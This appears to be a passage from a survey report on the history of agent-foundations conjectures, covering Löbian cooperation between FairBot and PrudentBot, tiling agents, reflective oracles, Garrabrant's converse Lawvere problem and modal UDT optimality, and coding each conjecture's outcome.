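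Slepnev wrote that he "may have a tentative proof" that the first program returns 1 and that A and B cooperate. He had studied the subject for four days and thought the proof was probably wrong or incomplete. His argument followed the proof of Löb's theorem almost line by line.

The program in *AI cooperation in practice* only has to find a finite proof to return 1, and Löb's theorem shows how to construct one. Some readers expected an infinite regress, in which the program must determine whether it will return 1 before it can return 1, and so on until the search runs out and it returns 0. This regress doesn't occur because the program doesn't have to follow its own reasoning step by step.

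Another reader argued that if both searches failed, both programs would return 0, and because these values match, the programs should have cooperated. Slepnev answered that this confuses truth with provability, because two programs can return the same value without either having a proof that they will. The distinction also explains why A defects against an opponent that always defects: its search finds no proof that the two return the same value. We can predict this, because such a proof would make A return 1 while the opponent returned 0, and its conclusion would be false. A cannot use this argument because it cannot prove that its own proof checker is correct.

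A more serious question was whether the proof would fit within the program's limit. Slepnev had only a "very rough" argument that it would. The proof also seemed too long to find in practice. Slepnev guessed that it would be about 10,000 symbols long, and one reader estimated that a computer the size of the universe could search by brute force only up to about 500. Another reader suggested that the programs give each other proofs along with their source code, since checking a proof is far easier than finding one.

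Slepnev posted his proofs on the LessWrong wiki, and several readers checked them. In *Loebian cooperation, version 2* (2012), he recast the idea as a game in which two people each submit a program, and stated the result as a theorem.

### Two copies of FairBot

The standard version came out of a MIRI workshop in April 2013. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) define FairBot as the program that cooperates if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. They credit Slepnev with the proof that FairBot cooperates with itself. To show that the two programs need not be identical, they also prove that two separate implementations of FairBot cooperate. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B the sentence "the second FairBot cooperates with the first".

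1. By the definition of FairBot, PA ⊢ □B → A and PA ⊢ □A → B.
2. Together these give PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B).
3. A proof of A ∧ B yields a proof of each half, so PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B).
4. Lines 2 and 3 give PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ A ∧ B.

Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate. Slepnev's original test works for the same reason. A proof that A and B return the same value would make both return 1, so its conclusion would be true.

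Two FairBots cooperate with each other because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Mutual defection looks just as self-consistent, since both would defect if neither found a proof. If PA is sound, FairBot is also unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. Two FairBots can cooperate even if they use different logical systems. For example, one that assumes PA is consistent will cooperate with one that assumes PA is inconsistent, because both can use any proof in PA.

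### PrudentBot and other modal agents

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 points when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues considered this a real fault. They compared CooperateBot to a cold virus that could mutate and put its host in hospital but doesn't, since nobody feels obliged to repay such a virus by infecting friends.

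The improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates with an opponent X if and only if Peano arithmetic (PA) proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot, and PA+1 (PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent) proves that X defects against DefectBot, which always defects. PrudentBot needs the stronger system because FairBot defects against DefectBot only when its search for a proof that DefectBot cooperates fails. PA cannot prove that this search fails without proving that PA is consistent.

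Both programs are modal agents, meaning that each acts according to a formula of provability logic in which every statement about the opponent's behaviour lies inside the provability operator □. The formula may mention how the opponent acts towards this agent and towards simpler modal agents. Barasz and colleagues prove that the formulas of two modal agents determine how they act towards each other, so rewriting an agent's code without changing its behaviour makes no difference. Such a rewrite can change how CliqueBot treats an agent, so CliqueBot is not a modal agent.

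Evaluating the formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the result of any match. At each level, □A counts as true if A is true at every lower level, so every □A is true at level 0. The table shows the action of the program named first, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Match | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
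| FairBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against DefectBot | C | D | D | D |
| PrudentBot against CooperateBot | C | C | D | D |
| PrudentBot against FairBot | C | C | C | C |
| PrudentBot against PrudentBot | C | C | C | C |

The program's real action is the one its row settles on. PA proves that the program takes an action if that action appears at every level, and PA+n proves it if the action appears at every level from n onwards. So PA proves that PrudentBot cooperates with itself, PA+1 proves that it defects against DefectBot, and PA+2 is needed to prove that it defects against CooperateBot.

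To cooperate with FairBot without also cooperating with CooperateBot, PrudentBot must check how its opponent treats a third program. Suppose a modal agent checks only whether its opponent cooperates with it. If PA proves that this agent cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that FairBot will find that proof and cooperate in return. The agent then cannot distinguish FairBot from CooperateBot, so it must cooperate with both. Barasz and colleagues published these results with proofs, so the results were never conjectures and get no outcome code.

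### Searches with a limit

FairBot as defined might search forever, but a real program has to stop. Barasz and colleagues allowed unlimited searches in their proofs because proofs about length limits are untidy. They wrote that bounded versions of Löb's theorem were well known to logicians, so all their theorems would hold for programs that halt, given suitable parameters. They did not prove this, so it is an informal conjecture.

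A limit threatens the argument because the proof of Löb's theorem turns given proofs into longer ones. Cooperation might be provable, but only by a proof too long for the programs to find. Andrew Critch answered this objection in *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019). Let □ₖA mean that A has a proof of at most k characters, and let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, use the theorem in this form:

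If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k above some k₁, then there is a k₂ such that it proves p(k) for every k above k₂.

Here f must be an increasing computable function that grows at least as fast as some multiple of log k. For two copies of a FairBot with limit k, take p(k) to be "they cooperate" and f(k) to be k. If p(k) has a proof of at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate, so p(k) is true. The theorem then gives a single proof that covers every k above k₂. Applying it to a particular k adds about log k symbols, so for large enough k the whole proof fits within the limit.

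The theorem also requires a proof system that can express every computable function, write the number k in about log k symbols and use abbreviations. The system must also be able to verify a proof of a given length with an internal proof at most a fixed number of times longer. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) replaced these assumptions with a concrete system. They proved that the length of the internal proof in this system is at most polynomial in the length of the original, which is enough for FairBot, and checked the whole argument in the proof assistant Lean.

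Slepnev's conjecture is coded "proved after restatement" because he named a particular limit, and the theorem establishes only that some limit is large enough. Nobody seriously doubts that 3 ↑⁴ 3 exceeds the threshold, but its value is unknown. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit value as an open problem. The practical objection of 2010 has only a partial answer. Critch and colleagues point out that two programs that happen to try the right proof first will cooperate in a fraction of a second. Against DefectBot, though, a program that does a complete search has to go all the way to its limit.

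The wider claim by Barasz and colleagues, that all their theorems carry over, is still open. A bounded PrudentBot must prove within its limit that an opponent's search fails, and such proofs can be long. The difficulty shows up in a program that cooperates if it finds a proof that it defects, and otherwise defects. Finding such a proof would make the program cooperate and the proof's conclusion false, so it finds none and defects. The proof system therefore cannot always prove that a search fails within that search's own limit. If it could, the program would find that proof, which amounts to a proof that it defects, and would cooperate.

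Duclaux and colleagues trace the difficulty to a question about consistency. For each n, PA proves that no PA proof of up to n symbols ends in a contradiction. Logicians know that proving this takes at least n^ε symbols for some fixed ε > 0, but not whether about n symbols are enough. If PrudentBot uses the same limit for both its searches, it cooperates with itself when this consistency proof fits within the limit and defects when it does not. Giving the search about DefectBot a far larger limit seems to avoid the problem, because a complete record of the opponent's failed search would then fit. Barasz and colleagues allowed for a choice of parameters, so their claim may well be right.

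### What experts guessed

Over several talks, Critch and colleagues informally asked around 100 computer science graduate students and faculty what a bounded FairBot would do against itself. After about five minutes of discussion in small groups, around 95 per cent guessed that its proof search would run out and it would defect. Most gave the same reason as the LessWrong readers of 2010, that a proof of cooperation would have to contain an endless chain of programs reasoning about each other.

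The audiences' guess would be coded "refuted" as a conjecture, but it does not belong in a count of researchers' conjectures, because nobody published it or spent more than a few minutes on it. The percentage is also less impressive than it looks, since people who had discussed the question in groups did not guess independently, and the speakers had presumably chosen a puzzle with a surprising answer. In the blog post *OSGT is weird*, Critch himself calls the finite proof of cooperation "super-weird". Still, almost everyone with relevant training made the same mistake, for a reason that sounds convincing.

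Two copies of a companion program, CUPOD ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection"), defect against each other when their proof-length limits are large. Many readers made the opposite mistake here, expecting CUPOD to reach mutual cooperation more easily than FairBot. The Löbian argument works just as well for "they defect", because CUPOD defects when it finds a proof that its opponent will defect.

In a paper about Löb's theorem, Critch and colleagues describe a program called DIMCID that defects if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. In an exercise marked "easy", they said that DIMCID and CooperateBot would both cooperate. Duclaux and colleagues refuted this claim, so it is coded "refuted". Any proof that DIMCID defects is also a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", because the first half of that sentence would be false. So if DIMCID provably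 defects, it does defect. By the bounded Löb theorem, it therefore defects against every opponent once its limit is large enough. The same kind of vacuous implication causes the agent's error in the five-and-ten problem.

### The open problems of 2022

Critch and colleagues' final list has ten open problems. The table shows the three for which they guessed an answer (problems 1, 3 and 4) and three others on which Duclaux and colleagues made progress. Critch and colleagues call the bounded FairBot DUPOC ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation"). CIMCIC is a program that cooperates if it proves "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates".

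| Problem | Guess in 2022 | Position in November 2026 | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Can a proof that refers to itself replace the usual self-referential sentence in proving Löb's theorem? | Yes | No answer from Duclaux and colleagues | Open |
| 3. DUPOC against CUPOD | DUPOC defects, CUPOD cooperates | Guess correct | Proved after restatement |
| 4. Can two DUPOCs run on an ordinary computer and cooperate? | Yes | No answer from Duclaux and colleagues | Open |
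| 5. CUPOD against CIMCIC | None | Depends on open questions about bounded consistency | Open |
| 6. DUPOC against DIMCID | None | Both defect | Proved as stated |
| 9. Is there a bounded PrudentBot? | None | One can write the program, but its behaviour towards itself is undecided | Open |

The plausibility argument for Problem 3 needed only one repair. DUPOC and CUPOD are mirror images, so it seemed that they should take opposite actions against each other. Since DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, it would have to defect while CUPOD cooperated. Critch and colleagues saw a gap in this argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the programs does not swap them inside the proof checker, so the mirror image of a short proof might be longer.

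Duclaux and colleagues closed the gap by designing a proof system in which exchanging the two actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The outcome then holds for every limit. The code is "proved after restatement" because they changed the setting from the original problem, which concerned a broad class of proof systems.

The answer to problem 6 follows from the refuted exercise. DIMCID always defects when its limit is large, so DUPOC can find no proof that DIMCID cooperates, and defects too. This report therefore counts the problem as solved, but not as a correct guess. Duclaux and colleagues consider problem 9 answered because a bounded version of PrudentBot exists. This report classifies it as open because PrudentBot was interesting for cooperating with itself while exploiting CooperateBot, and nobody has shown that the bounded version does both.

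For problem 4, Duclaux and colleagues prove in Lean what the programs would do, but they describe actually carrying out the searches as computationally impractical.

### Payor's lemma

James Payor found a shorter argument for a related kind of cooperation. His lemma, which has a six-line proof, is that if PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x, then PA ⊢ x.

1. PA ⊢ x → (□x → x), because a true sentence follows from anything.
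2. By P1 and P2, PA ⊢ □x → □(□x → x).
3. By assumption, PA ⊢ □(□x → x) → x.
4. Lines 2 and 3 give PA ⊢ □x → x.
5. By P1, PA ⊢ □(□x → x).
6. Lines 3 and 5 give PA ⊢ x.

The proof of Löb's theorem needs a self-referential sentence and the property P3, that PA can verify its own provability claims. Payor's proof uses neither but relies instead on a stronger assumption, so it does not prove Löb's theorem or settle problem 1.

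*Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, a forum post from February 2023, applies the lemma to groups. Let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". Each program cooperates if it can prove □x → x, meaning that the group would cooperate if its cooperation were provable. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* calls such a group "trustworthy". If every program follows this rule, the lemma's assumption holds and they all cooperate. By the February post's estimate, the proofs are about a third as long and complex. These programs follow a different rule from FairBot's, so the lemma gives a simpler way to design cooperative programs, but the theorem about FairBot still depends on Löb's theorem. The lemma appeared with its proof, so it needs no code.

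Researchers also hoped that the lemma would work for agents that act on probabilities. Critch and colleagues had already analysed a DUPOC that cooperates with probability q if it proves that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. The probability that two of these programs both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, or 80 per cent when q is 0.9. These programs still need strict proofs about each other's probabilities. A more realistic agent would cooperate when it was confident enough that the other would, but Löb's theorem fails in the theories of logical uncertainty that let an agent assign probabilities to statements about its own beliefs.

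*Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* claimed that Payor's lemma holds in that logic. The post's author now stands by only "some of the core intuitions". The forum wiki's page on *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, still describes the probabilistic version as a possibility and introduces its benefits with "If it works out". The proposed extension is therefore coded as "open".

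## Agents that trust and model themselves

An agent that replaces itself with a successor has to approve a long series of decisions that it cannot foresee, whereas FairBot has to establish only one fact about one opponent. Researchers tried to justify this approval first with proofs and then with probabilities. They also looked for agents that could all model one another accurately at the same time.

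### Successors as strong as their parents

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff gave the problem of successors its standard form in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it would approve building an agent like itself, with the same goals, which would in turn approve another. Their agents act only on what they can prove, so they face the Löbian obstacle, which LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* describes as being unable to trust later agents that share the same axioms.

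The agent can still trust successors with weaker axioms. Let T₀ be PA, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus every sentence of the form "if Tₙ proves A, then A". An agent that reasons in T₅ can approve a successor that reasons in T₄, which can approve one that reasons in T₃. Each successor reasons in a weaker theory than its predecessor, even if its hardware is better. After five replacements, the agent reasons in PA, and the sequence has no weaker theory for the next successor.

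Fallenstein found a way to avoid the loss, which Yudkowsky and Herreshoff included under the name "parametric polymorphism". Take PA, add a symbol κ that stands for some unspecified natural number, and call the new theory T. Besides the axioms of PA, T has an axiom for each formula φ:

κ > 0 → (□φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1)),

where □ now means provability in T. These axioms are true whatever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, they claim nothing. If they are true when κ is k, then every theorem of T is true when κ is k, and this is what they claim when κ is k + 1.

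Suppose each agent acts only after proving in T that its action keeps the world safe for the next κ steps. We leave aside what it does when it finds no proof. The parent can reason about a successor as follows.

1. The successor will act only on a proof that its action is safe for κ steps.
2. If κ > 0, the new axioms imply that the successor's action really is safe for κ − 1 steps.
3. The parent checks its own step directly. Together with line 2, this makes κ safe steps.
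4. If κ = 0, there is nothing to check.

The parent has met its own standard for building the successor. The successor uses the same theory and standard, so it can build a successor of its own, and so on indefinitely.

The parent's trust in its successor is still incomplete. T cannot prove that κ > 0, because it would then prove □A → A for every sentence A that does not mention κ, and by Löb's theorem it would be inconsistent. So the parent cannot conclude unconditionally that an ordinary theorem is true because its successor will have proved it. It also cannot conclude that the world will be safe for every number of steps, although somebody reasoning outside T can. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regarded the underlying puzzle as only partly solved and left open how a self-modifying agent that reasons with probabilities should make decisions.

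### What probability repaired

Perhaps the trouble came from demanding certainty. Alfred Tarski had shown in the 1930s that a consistent theory containing arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences, since it could then construct a sentence that says of itself that it is false. In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked how close a theory could come if it assigned probabilities instead. They added a symbol P to the language, so that sentences could mention their own probabilities, and proved that some coherent assignment P satisfies the following reflection principle for every sentence φ and all rational numbers a and b:

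if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

So P is certain of its own probabilities to any desired precision, but not of their exact values, and this exception makes the principle consistent. Let G be a sentence equivalent to "P(G) < 1/2". If P(G) were below 1/2, P would be certain of that, hence certain of G, and P(G) would be 1. If P(G) were above 1/2, P would be certain of that too, and P(G) would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so P(G) must be exactly 1/2. P is then certain that P(G) lies within any given interval around 1/2, however narrow, but assigns probability 1/2 to P(G) being below 1/2.

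This gives an agent accurate knowledge of its beliefs, but a parent needs something more, which is permission to rely on them. We would like the probability of φ to be at least 1/2, given that P assigns φ at least 1/2. The sentence G breaks this rule. Given that P(G) is at least 1/2, G is false by definition, so its conditional probability is 0. (Logical inductors satisfy a softened rule of this kind, with a slightly blurred threshold.)

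P also cannot be certain that the reflection principle holds. Let H be equivalent to "P(H) < 1". If P(H) were below 1, then by the principle P would be certain of that, and so of H, which would make P(H) equal to 1. So P(H) is 1, which means P is certain of H and therefore certain that P(H) is below 1. If P were also certain of the principle and of its own coherence, it could repeat this argument and become certain that P(H) is 1, which is a contradiction. Finally, the principle softened Tarski's limit but did not provide an agent, and the existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem that gives no method for computing P.

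Work on tiling has continued with agents that maximise expected utility. Such an agent needs only to expect that its successor's choices will turn out at least as well as the alternatives, not to endorse every sentence the successor will believe. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but he gave no positive result. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch some basic positive results for expected-utility maximisers that follow several versions of updateless decision theory.

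Their results assume that the agent knows what its future self will judge best. The research notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relax this assumption. An error of ε in that knowledge adds only ε to the error in the final result. But the error has to shrink towards zero as the agent learns, for every self-modification it might consider, or the agent may always have a reason to rewrite itself. Nobody has shown that a realistic learner meets this condition. *Seeking Collaborators*, which describes the tiling project and invites others to join, mentions that its author has no funding for it. The Löbian obstacle is coded "open" because people are still working on it and no solution has satisfied them. A scorer who took the hope of 2013 to be only about agents that act on proof might prefer "refuted then repaired", with Fallenstein's κ as the repair.

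### An oracle for matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins if the coins agree, and the mismatcher wins if they differ. If each player is a program that tries to simulate the other and respond, neither ever finishes, because the matcher simulates the mismatcher simulating the matcher, and so on.

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano proposed reflective oracles in 2015 to avoid this problem. A query to the oracle consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle must answer yes if the program outputs 1 on that input with probability greater than p, and no if the probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random. The program may itself consult the oracle, so the oracle's answers have to be correct about programs whose behaviour depends on those answers.

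The matcher asks whether the mismatcher shows heads with probability greater than 1/2. It shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if the answer is no. The mismatcher asks the same question about the matcher, but shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if the answer is no.

1. Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability above 1/2. The matcher gets a yes and always shows heads. The mismatcher then also gets a yes and always shows tails, which contradicts the supposition.
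2. Suppose the mismatcher shows heads with probability below 1/2. The matcher always shows tails, so the mismatcher gets a no and always shows heads, which is again a contradiction.
3. The mismatcher must therefore show heads with probability exactly 1/2. The same reasoning applies to the matcher.

The only consistent oracle answers each program's query with a fair coin flip. The programs contain no randomness themselves, but with these answers they play the game's only Nash equilibrium, the pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. The diagonal trick that defeats ordinary predictors fails for the same reason. A program that queries the oracle about its own more likely output, then returns the opposite, returns each output with probability one half.

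Programs that might run forever need extra care. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) uses a definition in which the oracle is asked whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. It must answer yes when p is below 0.3 and no when p is above 0.5, and it may give either answer in between. The oracle therefore treats the remaining 0.2 as if the program had stopped and produced an output.

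The first proof that reflective oracles exist was non-constructive and used the axiom of choice. Leike and colleagues replaced it with a search. At stage k, a partial oracle covers the first k queries, with answer probabilities rounded to multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. A program can check this partial oracle by running the machines in those queries for k steps, then extend it or go back and try another. In the limit this yields a reflective oracle, though no one knows at any stage how close the current answers are to the final ones. It follows that reflective oracles cannot determine whether an arbitrary program halts. If they could, a program could use that ability to work out what this particular oracle would answer about that program, then do the opposite without any randomness.

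### A grain of truth

The oracle is also relevant to an older question in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that players in an infinitely repeated game will approach a Nash equilibrium if each updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, responds optimally, and initially gives the others' actual strategies positive probability. Guaranteeing this last condition, called the "grain of truth", requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about the class itself.

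It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any belief about which member a player faces. One example, in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, is the class of strategies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until the opponent defects, and then always defect. If we add tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response may fall outside the class. This is the usual outcome, because an optimal predictor generally has to be more powerful than the things it predicts.

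Leike and colleagues used the class of all strategies that a program with a reflective oracle can compute. This class contains every computable strategy, as well as the optimal responses to beliefs over the class, because computing those responses requires only the same oracle. If the players do not know the rules of the game, however, the class does not ensure that they learn to respond optimally, since a Bayesian player may avoid an action that it wrongly thinks ruinous and never discover its mistake. The 2016 result therefore uses Thompson sampling, in which a player draws one hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts on it for a while, and draws again. For every ε > 0, the probability that each player is within ε of its best response approaches 1 over time.

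Leike points out in his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), that two such players may end up in a bad equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both defect forever.

Nine years later, a group that included two of the three original authors corrected the earlier paper. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) write that the earlier paper, which concentrated on Thompson sampling, "did not fully correctly formulate or prove" a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem. They give a solution for known repeated games in which the players are Bayesian throughout. They also extend the oracle to programs with more than two possible outputs. In repeated matching pennies, players who care little about future rounds come to randomise almost evenly, although Bayesian reasoning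 does not require them to.

Several theorems seem to rule out such a result. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed in 2001 that players of matching pennies will almost surely fail to learn to predict each other if the payoffs are changed by small random amounts drawn from a continuous range. A rational player randomises only when its two actions have exactly equal value, and a random change to the payoffs almost always breaks the tie. Wyeth and colleagues answer that their class is countable and so does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes. Within the class, the oracle can make the two values exactly equal through the probabilities it assigns to programs that never halt. The reply is correct, but it shows how much the theorem depends on the oracle.

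The approach also requires every player to use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to see what could justify this assumption for separate players, and suggest that it may suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend for an agent that models only itself. Catt and colleagues proposed such an agent, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It predicts its own future actions instead of planning them. They assumed that its strategy belonged to the class of strategies it considered possible, but did not construct a class for which this was true. The oracle-computable strategies form such a class.

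Game theorists posed the grain of truth problem long before the alignment forums existed, so it gets no outcome code here.

### A space of all agents

On 31 March 2017, in *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, Garrabrant asked whether a world of agents that observe each other could be built using topology instead of programs or oracles. Let X be a space whose points are agents. Each agent observes another and takes one of two actions, so its policy is a function from X to [0,1] that gives the probability of the first action. Policies should be continuous, so that a small change in the observed agent makes only a small change in the response. The map from agents to policies should also be continuous, and every continuous policy should belong to some agent. The problem is whether any space X has a continuous map onto [0,1]^X, the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1].

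Most people's first reaction was that it could not, because Cantor's diagonal argument shows that no set maps onto the set of all its subsets. That argument does not apply here. Suppose f maps X onto [0,1]^X, and let g be any continuous function from [0,1] to itself. The policy that responds to each agent x with probability g(f(x)(x)) is continuous, so it belongs to some agent b. Applying b's policy to b itself gives

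f(b)(b) = g(f(b)(b)),

so g has a fixed point, a value that it leaves unchanged. This is a case of William Lawvere's fixed-point theorem of 1969. For subsets, g can be the function that swaps true and false, which has no fixed point, and so the map cannot exist. But every continuous function from [0,1] to itself does have a fixed point, by the simplest case of Brouwer's theorem, and the contradiction never arrives.

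Garrabrant also wanted such a space because it would allow a proof of the one-dimensional Brouwer theorem from Lawvere's theorem, which would connect two families of results. Lawvere's theorem underlies the results of Gödel and Löb, while Brouwer's theorem and its relatives underlie Nash equilibria, logical inductors and reflective oracles.

He did not say which answer he expected. He offered a test for false solutions. A construction must be wrong if it would work equally well with a circle in place of [0,1], because rotating a circle leaves no point fixed. He had first asked for a map that is also one-to-one with a continuous inverse. Eisenstat showed that this is impossible, since it would provide a way to choose a fixed point for every function so that the chosen point varies continuously with the function. No such choice exists, because if an S-shaped graph that crosses the diagonal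 only near its left end rises slowly until it crosses only near its right end, the chosen fixed point has to jump at some moment.

### Eisenstat's answer and Simmons's obstacles

In November 2017, Eisenstat answered the question "in spirit" in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem*. He replaced continuous functions with functions that a program can compute using a reflective oracle. The numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on serve as agents, and a policy responds to each number with a probability. A single such program f covers all the agents, and for every oracle-computable policy there is an agent i such that f, given i, follows that policy.

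Ordinary computation has no such f for functions that always return an answer, because one could diagonalise against it. The oracle avoids this problem by turning any program that might run forever into one that almost surely halts. The new program repeatedly halves the range containing the old one's output probability, using the oracle to choose which half to keep. A reader remarked that the theorem essentially says a universal machine exists, which is a standard idea in the theory of computation, and someone replied conceding the point.

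*Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* also derives Brouwer's theorem from the result, but the derivation is circular, because the proof that reflective oracles exist relies on a generalisation of that theorem. Eisenstat acknowledged this and said that the topological questions remained open. He found his version equally satisfying for studying agents that reason about each other.

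Others kept working on the topology. David Simmons, commenting under *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory*, ruled out large classes of spaces. His main theorem is that no metric space, meaning a space with distances between its points, has a uniformly continuous map of the required kind. A map is uniformly continuous if the same input precision guarantees a given output precision everywhere. Any candidate map has some fixed relation between input and output precision, and Simmons built a uniformly continuous function that needs more precise input than the map allows. This is a diagonal argument about how fast the functions vary, and it works even though the diagonal argument about their values fails.

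He deduced from a variant of this theorem that X cannot be a locally compact Polish space, a class that includes the line, the plane and most spaces studied in geometry. Another participant found several mistakes in early versions of his proofs and accepted the corrected ones. A reader thought that the real line with the whole numbers removed might be a solution, but found that the argument was wrong. In January 2019 the same reader proved instead that no manifold or countable union of manifolds is a solution.

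### From yes to no

Rupert McCallum then announced that the answer was yes, and submitted a paper to *Geometry and Topology*. Each of his agents was an uncountably long string of 0s and 1s, with length equal to the first uncountable ordinal. Garrabrant had asked for a single space, but Alex Mennen pointed out that McCallum's construction used one notion of closeness when treating agents as having policies and a coarser one when treating them as things being observed.

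In May 2020 the answer became no, when McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, added a theorem that no single space can work and kept the construction with two topologies as a substitute. The argument is by contradiction and relies on Lawvere's proof being constructive. If the space and the map exist, one can choose a restricted collection of real numbers, closed under computation, that contains a code for the map but is too small to satisfy Brouwer's theorem. Some continuous function from [0,1] to itself should then have no fixed point in the collection, but Lawvere's proof, applied there, would produce one. For this decisive step, McCallum writes only that there "should be no difficulty" in carrying out Lawvere's proof inside the collection.

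The written proof has a more serious fault. Every continuous function from [0,1] to itself has a fixed point computable from the function. If some rational number is a fixed point, that point is computable. If none is, one can compute whether the function's value at any rational x is above or below x, and repeatedly halving the interval closes in on a fixed point. A collection closed under computation therefore contains a fixed point for each such function in it. The known examples of computable functions without computable fixed points need at least two dimensions. The contradiction that the proof relies on does not arise, so the proof fails as written, although its conclusion may be true.

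Nobody seems to have raised this in public. Commenting on McCallum's announcement, *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, Mennen corrected a side remark about computational complexity but did not discuss the main theorem. In the six years since, it appears that no journal has published the preprint and nobody has independently checked it.

*The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) later achieved Garrabrant's second aim in a different setting. It constructs a topos, a mathematical universe with its own internal logic, in which the natural numbers map onto the real numbers. The construction starts from a sequence discovered by Joseph Miller. The sequence contains every number between 0 and 1 that a program can compute from it, provided the program gets the same number however the sequence is encoded. Similarly, a reflective oracle must give correct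 answers about programs that consult it.

In this universe, the natural numbers also map onto all functions from the natural numbers to [0,1], which is Garrabrant's condition with numbers as agents. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem follows from Lawvere's there in every dimension, but the law of excluded middle fails. The result does not settle whether an ordinary topological space could satisfy Garrabrant's condition.

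The history supports at least three outcome codes, with "yes, such a space exists" as the claim.

| Rule for accepting an answer | Code |
|---|---|
| The latest announcement counts | Refuted |
| Only a checked answer to the exact question counts | Abandoned, if nobody has worked on the exact question since 2020 |
| A result that does the question's job also counts | Answered in spirit |

This report codes Garrabrant's question as "answered in spirit", though a scorer using the loosest rule early in 2020 would have recorded "proved as stated". Garrabrant wrote in October 2017 that reflective oracles might have all the benefits he hoped for from an even stronger kind of space, except simplicity. Eisenstat's theorem the next month covered that stronger version too. The code is less certain than most because Garrabrant's question reappeared as an open problem when the Alignment Forum launched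 a year later.

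## Claims that one decision procedure is best

An agent that builds successors like itself passes on its decision procedure, so its designers want to know that no other procedure is better. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a precise process that takes a description of a problem and identifies the best available decision. Researchers have repeatedly suggested that updateless decision theory (UDT) comes close. They argue that a UDT agent that reasons by proof should do at least as well as any rival on every fair problem, but whether this is true depends on exactly how the claim is worded.

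### Fair problems and the optimality theorem

No decision theory can help an agent in a problem where it is penalized for the programming language it is written in. Researchers therefore call a problem fair, or extensional, if the outcome depends only on what the agent does and not on how it decides. Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor is fair in this sense, because every agent gets $1,000,000 if it takes one box and $1,000 if it takes both.

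A problem is provably fair, which is stricter than being fair, if GL, the logic of provability, proves that any two agents taking the same action get the same outcome. In Fallenstein's counterexample to the proof-length conjecture, an action yields 10 unless PA proves that the agent will not take it. PA is sound, so every agent that takes the action gets 10, and the problem is fair. But PA cannot rule out that it has proved something false about one of the agents, so the problem is not provably fair.

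Modal UDT, the agent in Fallenstein's example, goes through the outcomes from best to worst until it can prove that some action leads to one, then takes that action. *Improving the modal UDT optimality result* starts from a theorem with a short proof. For every provably fair problem, there is a true sentence φ such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA plus φ, gets the best outcome any agent could get.

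1. Because the problem is fair, each action has a fixed outcome. Let φ be the table of actions and outcomes, let j be the best outcome in it, and let i be an action that leads to j.
2. PA plus φ proves "if I take i, the outcome is j", because fairness is provable and φ supplies the entry for i. The search therefore stops here at the latest.
3. Suppose it stops earlier, at a proof that some other action leads to an outcome at least as good as j. The agent then takes that action. PA is sound and φ is true, so the promised outcome really follows. No action leads to anything better than j, so the outcome must be j itself.

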